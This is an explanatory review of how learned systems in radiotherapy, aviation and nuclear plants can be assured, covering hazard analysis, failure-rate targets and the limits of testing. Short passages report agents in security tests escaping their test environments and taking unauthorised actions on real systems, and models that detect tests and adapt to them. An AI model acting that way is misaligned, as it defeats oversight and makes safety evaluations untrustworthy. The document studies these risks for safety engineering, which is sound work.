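# Assuring the trustworthiness of AI in healthcare, aviation and nuclear power: the research challenges

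## What assurance means and why learned systems are hard to assure

Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that a system's harmful failures will be rarer than a stated bound. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and medical device manufacturers have done this for decades, and regulators rely on it when deciding whether a new system may enter service. The established methods assume that designers can explain every part of what they built. In machine learning, however, engineers choose a network's structure and a set of examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. A learned system is one with at least one part made this way.

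Suppose a hospital wants a program that flags X-rays with signs of disease. An airline wants one that advises a pilot, after an engine warning, whether to divert and to which airport. A nuclear operator wants one that reads the plant's sensors during a fault and identifies the likely cause for control-room staff. A person makes the final decision in all three cases, but the program can still contribute to harm if the radiologist passes over an unflagged image, the pilot heads for an unsuitable runway, or the operators treat the wrong fault. Before allowing any of these programs, a regulator would need to know what counts as a wrong answer, which patients, flights or plant states the program is meant for, how often it is wrong in those cases, and what would prevent a wrong answer from causing an injury.

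Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means nothing until someone has defined failure and specified the operating conditions and the evidence. Failure is harder to define than it seems. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair, even though no single component has obviously failed.

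### Failures, faults, hazards and envelopes

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take their terms from the engineering of critical systems. A failure is a departure of the system from what it is required or expected to do, and a fault is the underlying cause. Between the two lies an error, a wrong value somewhere inside the system, which good design may catch before it spreads. In the reactor case, a broken temperature sensor is a fault, the false reading in the computer's memory is an error, and the wrong diagnosis on the screen is a failure. (Aviation regulators use "error" differently, for a mistake by a crew member, a mechanic or a developer.)

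A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, where risk combines how bad the harm is with how often it happens. Hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so software that is harmless in one place can be deadly in another. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own.

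The operating envelope, which many engineers call the "operational design domain", is the set of conditions, users and inputs for which a claim about the system holds. It has to include facts that developers may not have thought to record. The *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) from SafeTRANS, a German group of companies and researchers, gives the example of a diagnostic method that is valid for only one ethnic group. If the database does not record each patient's ethnic group, nobody can tell from the data where the method stops being valid.

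### The conventional process

Bloomfield and Rushby explain the process with an autopilot. Engineers first describe its environment, which includes the airframe, the weather, the crew, the sensors and the ways sensors fail. They then write requirements, which state what effect the autopilot must have on that environment (in one mode, it keeps the altitude within a certain range) but not how it does so. In the hazard analysis, they look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an uncommanded downward pitch, and write safety requirements to eliminate these or make them rare enough. A remedy can create new hazards. If the engineers add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, they must ask what happens when that system fails, so they repeat the analysis until its results stop changing.

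Engineers next write a specification, which describes how the system will work, and then implement it. They try to confine the critical functions to a few simple components and isolate these from the rest, because the strictest scrutiny is expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, for the most critical class of avionics, assurance typically costs more than development.

Three checks follow:

- **Intent:** would a system that worked exactly as specified meet the requirements, given the assumptions about its environment?
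- **Correctness:** does the implementation do what the specification describes, completely and in every case?
- **Innocuity:** can any part of the implementation that no requirement called for do harm? A programmer who needs two trigonometric functions usually installs a whole mathematics library, and someone must then show that the rest of it has no unacceptable effect.

The developers set out the results in an assurance case, a structured document that links a top claim about the system to the evidence for it.

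Each industry has its own version. British nuclear regulators, for instance, expect the justification of a computer-based system to have two "legs": evidence of excellent practice at every stage of production, and an independent examination of the finished system.

The process has worked better at verifying software than in the stages before it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements, although the techniques are elementary, mostly code review, automated inspection of the program text, and testing. The accidents came from the earlier stages, where people misjudged the environment or missed a hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, and the designers had not dealt with the likelihood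 and hazards of that single fault.

### How rare a failure must be

Civil aviation has the best-known target for failure rates. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures by their effects, up to "catastrophic", which means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a rate from this definition. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours.

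The International Federation of Airworthiness reaches the same figure by starting with an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the objective equally among them, which gives less than one accident per billion hours for each condition. The FAA treats such numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and no calculation can relax that rule.

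Much of the rest of industry uses IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the probability of failure on demand. At SIL 1 this may be between one in ten and one in a hundred. Each level is ten times stricter than the one before, so SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the measure is dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. Aviation has a separate scale for software, with levels from A to E.

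The usual measure for a reactor is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of operation that would seriously damage the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have set a goal of one in 100,000 for new plants. The American figure comes to roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, but it covers all causes across the entire plant, including pumps, pipes, software and human mistakes. The fault-diagnosis program therefore has no target of its own until analysts work out how often a wrong diagnosis would lead staff to take a wrong action, and which other protections would still work.

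For most medical devices, regulators weigh the probable benefit to patients against the probable risk rather than setting a fixed numerical target. A program that misses some tumours may be acceptable if patients fare better with it than without it, so the decision depends partly on how good the alternative is.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough common scale, on which a bound of 10⁻³ calls for weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ for modest and 10⁻⁹ for strong. They call their allocations speculative and want further analysis of where particular uses of AI belong on the scale. Towards the strong end, no feasible amount of testing is enough by itself. Engineers must also understand the design well enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults, which is hard to do with a neural network.

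### The same process with a neural network

The requirement for the X-ray program, to flag the images that show disease, is easy to state, but the specification is harder to write. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, observes that if anyone could state the right output for every possible input, programmers could probably build the function without AI. The developers have labelled images instead. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, states that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples.

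Checking intent then means checking whether the images and labels express what the requirement means. They can fail to do this even when every label is right. Adelard describes how a network meant to find anomalies in X-rays could fit its "specification" very well by learning to recognise the name of a hospital printed on the image, because most of the positive examples came from there.

Correctness is even harder to assure. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can do this dependably for a trained network, because no engineer assigned requirements to its weights. Adelard doubts that "fault" has a clear meaning inside a network, because even when the output is plainly wrong, there is no design decision to identify as the mistake. A network normally gives the same output for the same input, so its failures are in principle as systematic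 as those of other software. But nobody can predict which inputs will trigger them, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as if they were random.

The opacity also makes testing less effective. Testers of ordinary programs concentrate on boundary values, such as the highest permitted temperature, because they can count on orderly behaviour in between. They cannot count on this with networks, and Adelard reports defects far from any boundary that a tester would have thought to try. Innocuity is also harder to show, because one must be able to tell which parts are surplus before showing that they are harmless.

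Learned systems are also harder to recheck after a repair. When engineers correct a conventional program, they work out which components the change affects and recheck those. Retraining a network to stop it missing one kind of tumour alters its behaviour on all images, including those it used to get right. Even reordering the training data can produce a noticeably different model. Adelard concludes that almost any change to the data or the training process requires complete revalidation. Pan and colleagues extend the point to systems built around language models, where a new prompt, tool or policy can invalidate the evidence gathered for the previous configuration.

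As a result, both parts of the British nuclear approach, good development practice and independent examination, are weaker for learned systems. Good practice counts as evidence because each stage of development finds faults from earlier stages, which is unlikely to work when nobody can trace how the design intent leads to the system's behaviour. Independent examination of the trained model is often limited to testing it from the outside.

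So machine learning makes the verification stages harder, which aviation had under control, and does not help with the early stages, where the accidents originated. General-purpose models make the early stages harder too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the developer of such a model does not know the environment in which it will eventually be used, so whoever builds an application on top of it must write the requirements and do the hazard analysis.

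The National Academies compare the 97 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier on a standard benchmark with a common expectation in safety-critical engineering of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the classifier dates from 2019, it sorts pictures of everyday objects, and an error per picture is not equivalent to a failure per flight hour. But the two error rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, and a classifier with a thousandth of the errors would still fall short by more than four. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap, and that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though some of their components do not, for instance by adding radar where a camera may fail.

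This diagnosis rests more on expert analysis than on experiment, and two of its main sources are not independent, since Bloomfield has also written for Adelard. The National Academies committee reached a similar view separately. Bloomfield and Rushby say the necessary understanding is "currently" infeasible, and they would rather place simpler, well-understood components around the learned one. They acknowledge a rival school that seeks assurance for the learned component itself.

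The difficulty of assuring learned systems also matters less when failures would do less harm. Adelard considers a program that alerts a plant operator when its conclusion differs from the operator's, but leaves the decision to the operator. If the program's failures have negligible consequences, and recovering from them is no more dangerous than working without AI, using it may be justifiable even though nobody can show that it is highly reliable.

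### What the research agendas ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby call four topics urgent: hazard analysis suited to AI, layered architectures that check a system while it runs, grounds for trusting a learned component's model of its surroundings, and a better understanding of the mechanisms behind language, intelligence and cooperation.

The National Academies list ten gaps in knowledge at the end of 2024: data requirements, benchmarks, learning methods that withstand changing conditions, spurious correlations, explanation, representing uncertainty, calibrating it, verifying large networks, evaluation over the whole life cycle, and performance measures for specific scenarios.

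Adelard names eleven topics for the nuclear industry, including how to manage systems that change over time, how operators can detect an AI's mistakes, what competences those operators need, and which typical AI failures a hazard analysis should look for.

Most of the gaps the National Academies identify concern the learned component and its data, while Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on what surrounds that component, and Adelard gives more attention to the people in the control room. SafeTRANS had already raised some of these items in a text first drafted in 2021, which asked for dependable estimates of a network's uncertainty and ways to detect inputs outside its valid scope.

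## Analysing the risks of a system that learned its behaviour

Adelard lists hazard analysis as an unsolved problem, and so do Bloomfield and Rushby, although engineers have had methods for it for decades. Radiotherapy is a useful place to try those methods on a learned system. Before treatment, a clinician outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan. Planning software then works out beams that give a high dose inside the tumour outline and keep the dose to each organ under a limit. Hospitals can now buy neural networks that draw the outlines, which a clinician reviews, edits and uploads. If the network puts the spinal cord a centimetre from its true position and nobody notices, a beam may pass through the cord.

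### Failure modes and guidewords

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part, or a procedure step by step, and asks at each point what could fail, why, and what would follow. Many teams then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Because the scores are ranks, the product indicates priority and does not estimate probability. An outline that leaves out the lower end of the spinal cord might score 9, 3 and 6, which gives 162. If the developers make the software highlight missing sections, the detection score might fall to 2 and the product to 54.

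Nealon and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to assess an automated contouring and planning tool that their own institute was developing. According to the review *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, they identified 290 failure modes, and the largest group arose where staff edit, review and upload the outlines. FMEA suits those steps because staff can describe each one and its purpose.

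The network is harder to analyse because it has no parts with separate jobs that the team could examine one by one. The team can list "wrong outline" as a failure and look for its causes. The review suggests poor images, differences in resolution, artefacts in the scan, and unusual tumours or patients. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* adds differences between hospitals' protocols. People know of these causes because they have encountered them, and nothing in FMEA would reveal a cause that nobody has encountered. The network may also fail on most scans of one kind and hardly ever on others, so a single frequency score would not describe either kind.

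Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for process plants, starts from deviations instead of parts. The team takes each flow or signal in a design and combines it with a fixed set of guidewords. Applied to the outlines, some of the guidewords give:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The network leaves out an organ | The planning software sets no dose limit for it |
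| More | The outline of the cord is too large | The beams avoid part of a tumour beside it |
| Less | The outline of the cord is too short | A beam crosses the part left outside |
| Reverse | The network swaps the left and right kidneys | The wrong kidney gets the stricter limit |
| Other than | The network labels a loop of bowel as bladder | The limits apply to the wrong tissue |
| Late | The new outline arrives after planning has begun | The planner works from an old one |

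Using the guidewords requires no knowledge of how the network works internally, and they cover this output fairly well because an outline can be wrong in a limited number of ways. They don't show which scans will produce which deviation. They would also be much less useful for a program that writes free text, where "other than" covers almost every possible mistake.

### Control loops

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that, in this model, most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

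Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, here a radiation injury or an undertreated tumour. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The clinician controls the outlines by approving, editing or rejecting them, and the feedback is the picture on the screen. The analysts next consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

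- **Missing:** the clinician does not correct a misplaced outline.
- **Harmful when given:** the clinician "corrects" an outline that was right.
- **Badly timed:** the clinician approves the outlines before the latest scan has loaded.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the clinician edits the first 20 images and leaves the rest.

Last, the analysts look for reasons the clinician may stop checking the outlines early. The outlines may have been right for weeks, or the screen may show them all with the same crisp line, however uncertain the network was. Each reason leads to a design constraint, such as requiring the software to block the upload until the clinician has opened every image.

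STPA avoids FMEA's difficulty because it does not require a failure rate for the network. But it does not produce one either, so it cannot show that harmful failures are rarer than a stated bound. It is also slow. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive, dependent on experts, and used mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation.

Researchers have also applied STPA to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies it to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, reports emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. All of them lie in the software around the model, where ordinary engineering can address them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to the most advanced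 general-purpose systems and found that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This supports using some structured method but does not show that STPA finds more than FMEA or HAZOP would.

### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate core damage frequency. An event tree starts with an event that could lead to an accident and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The analysts assign a probability to each branch or cause, then combine the probabilities.

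For the contouring program, an event tree might start with a patient's arrival and then branch on whether the network draws the cord correctly, whether the clinician notices a mistake, and whether a later check of the plan catches it. The first branch needs an error rate, and the obvious choice is the average from a test. The following example, with invented figures, shows how using that average can go wrong.

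Suppose that 99% of patients have ordinary anatomy, and the network misplaces the cord in one in 10,000 of them. In the other 1%, earlier surgery has altered the anatomy, and the network misplaces the cord in 5%. The average error rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006, or 6 × 10⁻⁴.

Among 100,000 patients, this means about 10 errors in the ordinary group and 50 in the group with altered anatomy. Suppose also that clinicians catch every error in ordinary anatomy, where a misplaced cord looks plainly wrong, so accidents start only in the rare group. An analyst who draws an event tree for the 1,000 patients with altered anatomy and uses the average error rate on the first branch will expect 0.6 wrong outlines, when the true figure is 50. The average understates the relevant rate by a factor of about 80 (0.05 divided by 0.0006).

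The average gave the right total for the whole population, 60 errors in 100,000 patients, but it was wrong for this branch, which begins after the difficult cases have been selected. Safety systems are often in this position because they are used when conditions in a plant or an aircraft are unusual. The clinician's error rate may also be higher for these patients, in which case multiplying the two averages makes the estimate even less accurate.

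The average error rate also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where 3% of patients have altered anatomy, the same network has an average error rate of 1.6 × 10⁻³, nearly three times as high. Testing it only on patients without altered anatomy would give an error rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and would not reveal the problem.

If the analysts know that altered anatomy matters, they can give it its own branch. But the 5% failure rate may itself be an average across patients with metal implants, on whom the network nearly always fails, and patients without them. Analysts can keep splitting the groups, but they don't know which features of a scan affect the network, whereas the physics of a pump suggests which conditions to check. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, make a similar comparison with a power grid. Engineers can assess a grid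 by diagramming its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network into parts in this way.

Every method described so far compares a system's behaviour with an intended function. The contouring network has such a function, but a general-purpose model can be used for many different tasks. A hospital's chat assistant, for example, may summarise a letter and then answer a question about a drug dose. A false sentence that would be a nuisance in the summary could poison a patient if it appeared in the answer about the dose. The severity and the starting events therefore depend on the use, and the developer cannot list all the uses.

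### Medical software and the unknown probability

Medical device makers faced the problem of unknown failure rates long before they used neural networks, because nobody knew how to estimate the probability that an ordinary program contains a dangerous bug. ISO 14971, their general standard for risk management, requires them to estimate the severity and probability of harm. Where they cannot estimate the probability, they must list the possible consequences and use that list to evaluate and control the risk.

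The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail wherever a failure could lead to a hazard. A 2015 amendment kept this assumption but let manufacturers take account of protections outside the software, such as hardware, an independent program or a clinical procedure. The risk that remains after these protections determines the software's class. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, Class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C software could contribute to a serious injury or death. Developers must provide more design documentation and do more checking for the stricter classes.

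For the contouring program, the manufacturer assumes that the program has marked the spinal cord in the wrong place and asks what would stop the beam from hitting the cord. If the answer is the clinician's review, the manufacturer must justify relying on it. This approach avoids a falsely precise estimate of how likely the error is and directs attention to the safeguards.

Assuming a 100% chance of software failure is of limited use for learned systems. The assumption concerns software that does not behave as specified, but developers expect a network to make some errors even when everything works as intended. Anyone deciding whether the network does more good than harm needs to know how many scans it gets wrong, which they cannot learn from the assumption. Developers of learned systems can at least measure an error rate, which the author of an ordinary program usually cannot. But if they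 replace the cautious 100% with the average of 6 × 10⁻⁴, their figure will be 80 times too low for the patients at risk.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, draws on both medical standards, among others. It also refers to BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues think that much of the existing literature on risk can be applied to AI but that people who build AI systems often ignore it. They also note that much of it covers only direct physical harm.

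### Proposals for finding more of the failures

Some proposals try to improve the list of things that can go wrong. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. At Level 1 a technical component fails, as when a model gives a wrong prediction or invents a source. At Level 2 an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) fails in its operating loop by picking the wrong tool, relying on outdated memory or not stopping. At Level 3 the agent does something it was not authorised to do, such as invading someone's privacy. At Level 4 the fault lies in the network of agents or in its governance, as when several agents built on the same model make the same mistake.

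One incident can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues discuss security tests in which agents found a way out of their test environments (Level 1), continued past the intended boundary (Level 2) and took unauthorised actions on other people's real systems (Level 3). The organisers' oversight of the tests was also weak (Level 4). An analyst who stopped at Level 1 would close the network opening and leave the other three weaknesses in place.

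The paper turns the scheme into an FMEA table of twelve failure modes, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. For overconfidence, the warning sign is errors made with high confidence, and one control is to have the system abstain or refer the case to a person. The table would be a good checklist for the contouring program, since it covers changes in scanners and patients as well as miscalibrated confidence. But it gives no scores for severity or frequency, and several failure modes span two or three levels, so two teams might classify the same incident differently. The paper's three data examples concern self-driving cars and image classifiers, and none includes the agents for which Levels 2 to 4 were mainly devised.

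Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors start from "aspects" of a system rather than from known failures. These aspects are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessors trace a path from each aspect to possible harm. For the contouring program, the ability to upload outlines without review would be a significant affordance. Wisakanto and colleagues designed the method for general-purpose AI and for harm to society at large, so much of it is more than a hospital needs for a program with one job. Unlike FMEA, though, it offers a way to find hazards in a system with no fixed function.

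A third idea is to analyse how the network was made rather than the network itself. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), suggests an FMEA of the training process. People designed that process, so a team can list its steps, such as collecting the scans, labelling them and deciding when to stop training. At each step, the team can ask what could go wrong, such as a missing type of scanner or a labeller who draws the cord too narrowly. This restores the part-by-part search, but faults in the process are only loosely related to faults in the behaviour, and a perfectly run process can still produce a network that fails on altered anatomy.

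Engineers also cannot fix such faults one at a time, because retraining changes a network's behaviour as a whole. TR 5469 points out that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the remedies for others, so engineers cannot check each remedy separately.

### Proposals for estimating how often they happen

The other group of proposals concerns numerical estimates of risk. Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and have assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates in a report card. When there is little data, bands avoid the false precision of an exact figure, and critics can challenge the written assumptions.

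Using bands doesn't prevent the mistake in the contouring example. The average error rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, but the rate for patients with altered anatomy is two bands higher, between one in 100 and one in ten. An assessor who picks a band without specifying the group of patients will be wrong by as much as one who uses a decimal. Where the evidence is mostly expert opinion, the final grade can be no better than the experts' judgement.

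Existing integrity levels set failure rates per hour or per use. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) suggests a third kind of level for inputs that are "out of distribution", meaning unlike the network's training data. Certifiers would define grades of unfamiliarity, perhaps from "in-distribution" to "very far", estimate how often each grade occurs in service, and set a required performance for each.

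Lohn degraded 1,000 everyday photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and patches that hid part of the image, each at ten strengths. Five image classifiers, none retrained for the test, mostly got worse gradually rather than collapsing at some boundary. If that holds generally, testers can measure performance at each level of degradation.

Distance is hard to grade for medical scans. Lohn knew how far each photograph was from the original because he had set the strength of the blur himself, but there is no equivalent setting for patients. A scan from a new machine may differ in every pixel and cause no trouble, while a scan of a rerouted bowel may be close to normal by any simple measure of distance and still be misread by the network. Lohn accepts that the useful distances may turn out to be matters of judgement.

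The frequencies matter as much. Suppose that 0.9% of patients are "near" the training data, with an error rate of 2%, 0.1% are "far", with an error rate of 30%, and the rest are familiar, with an error rate of 0.01%. The far group then accounts for about half of all errors. If its true share is one patient in 300 rather than one in 1,000, total errors roughly double. The estimate therefore depends most on the far group's share and error rate, which the hospital knows least about.

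According to TR 5469, testers can put a statistical confidence interval on the error rate for a given distribution of inputs, but they cannot obtain a hard upper bound, and the interval is valid only if the test data resemble the data in service. The report recommends including rare events with serious consequences in the data more often than they occur naturally, in proportion to the risk. In the contouring example, a test with equal numbers of ordinary and altered patients would soon reveal the 5%.

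Estimating severity raises a similar sampling problem. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations, and warn that a few violations may be catastrophic while most are harmless. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 violations do one unit of damage each and the other does 10,000. The true average is about 11 units. A team that records 100 violations has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the severe ones, in which case it will report an average of 1.

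### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with functions that keep equipment in a safe state, such as an emergency shutdown. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. TR 5469 classifies uses of AI along two axes.

The first axis is the role of the AI. At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop such a system. At level C, it can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D, it is isolated from safety functions. Levels A and B each have a stricter and a milder form, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically. The report's scheme assumes that all learning at levels A to C takes place during development. Only a level D system may keep learning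 in service.

The second axis is how far existing standards apply to the technology. Class I technology can meet them as they are. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. One product can contain more than one class, since the program libraries under a neural network may be in Class I and the trained network in Class II or III.

For a nuclear plant's fault-diagnosis program, the first axis is helpful. If the plant's safety function depends on the diagnosis, the program is at level A. If the diagnosis is extra advice and the plant would be acceptably safe without it, the program is at level C and engineers can set less demanding requirements. The second axis is less helpful, because whether the network belongs in Class II or Class III depends on whether anyone can find methods that reduce the risk enough, which is what the engineers wanted to know.

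TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but is not binding. The British standards catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists it as current. A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. The German standards institute DIN lists Part 1 (requirements) and Part 2 (guidance) of *Artificial intelligence - Functional safety and AI systems* as projects that began in February 2025. Voting and comment on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage, and developers do not yet have a published text to rely on.

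### New theory or new measurements

Pan and colleagues argue that reliability engineers can start with the methods they already use, including FMEA, accelerated testing and the statistics of repeated failures. Some terms would need reinterpreting, so that retraining counts as a repair and exposure can be measured in tool calls as well as hours. They see the obstacle as a shortage of records that link each failure to the amount of use, the software version and the circumstances. Kapusta and colleagues take a similar position, leaving the choice of risk assessment method to the developer and concentrating on getting existing standards used.

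Wisakanto and colleagues argue that risk analysis for AI must go beyond traditional methods. They compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Such a system can fail in ways that no event tree includes, and its failure rate changes over time.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the scenarios, likelihoods and severities at the core of probabilistic risk assessment, and nobody proposes to replace probability theory. They disagree about whether an AI system's failure rate stays stable long enough to be measured.

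A contouring network that the manufacturer has frozen has a stable failure rate for a given mix of patients, so the comparison with self-rewriting logic does not fit it. Better records for each group of patients would remove much of the uncertainty about that rate. The same is true of a frozen program that advises pilots or reactor operators, although some cases there may be so rare that records accumulate very slowly.

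The case for new theory is stronger for general-purpose agents, because their models, tools and instructions change often. Pan and colleagues would treat each change as a repair and requalify the new version, which is sound in principle. But if the developer updates the agent every month and a useful count of failures takes a year to collect, the resulting estimate will apply to a version no longer in use. Wisakanto and colleagues also note that some models can detect tests and adapt to them. If they do, even a large test may not represent ordinary use.

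Better records also solve only part of the problem for frozen systems, because engineers have to decide in advance what to log. If nobody thought to record earlier surgery, engineers could not learn that it matters even from a million contouring records. The new methods for finding hazards are supposed to help, but lists of plausible hazards are easy to produce and hard to evaluate. A fair trial would give several teams the same system and a different method each, seal their lists and estimates, and compare them with the failures that occur over the following year.

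## How much testing can show about rare failures

A frozen network has a stable failure rate for a given mix of cases, so its developers can run it on many cases, count the mistakes and try to show that the rate is low enough. The rarer the failures have to be, the more cases the developers need. A hospital can collect enough cases to support a modest claim about an X-ray program's failure rate, but nobody could test an aircraft system for long enough to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours.

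### Counting clean tests

Suppose that a program fails on each case with the same unknown probability p, and that the result on one case does not affect the result on another. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester picks a small number a, usually 0.05, and rules out every value of p that would give a clean run a probability of a or less. After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − a that the failure probability is below p, as long as

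(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln a / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95% confidence requires about 3/p tests without a failure. If the claim is a failure rate per hour, hours of operation replace tests.

| Claim | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 2,995 tests |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 tests |
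| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | about 3 × 10⁹ hours |

A hospital with 3,000 reliably diagnosed X-rays could try to support the first claim. The nuclear operator would have to run its fault-diagnosis program on 30,000 simulated plant faults to support the second. Testing the third would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that with "95% confidence", a program whose failure rate is above the bound would pass every test at most 5% of the time. This does not mean a 95% probability that a program that passes is good enough. If developers submitted 100 programs that each failed once in 1,000 cases, about five would pass all 2,995 tests despite being inadequate. A program ten times better than the target can also fail, with a 26% chance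 of making at least one mistake in 2,995 cases.

A single mistake raises the number of tests required. The tester must now rule out values of p for which zero *or one* failure would be likely, so the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ a.

Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed for a bound of one in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. Allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The tester has to choose the allowance before starting. Someone who plans 2,995 tests, sees a failure and then extends the run to 4,740 gives the program a second chance to pass. A program with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

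If the developers retrain the network to correct the mistake, the count goes back to zero. They also need new cases, since passing the old ones would show little about a network adjusted to pass them.

### Why more testing does not reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 explain why it is hard to measure rare failures in conventional software by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

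One possible shortcut is to extrapolate. As programmers find and remove bugs, failures become rarer, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five repairs. According to the curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

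Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving later repairs to remove faults that rarely caused failures. In the testing of one command-and-control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

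Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. The time this saves depends on how often the system receives an input in service and how long each test takes. If a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.1 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. Flight control is like the first system, while an X-ray program is closer to the second, since it may receive a few images an hour and process each quickly. Computing time is then a small obstacle compared with finding enough different patients and establishing the right answer for each.

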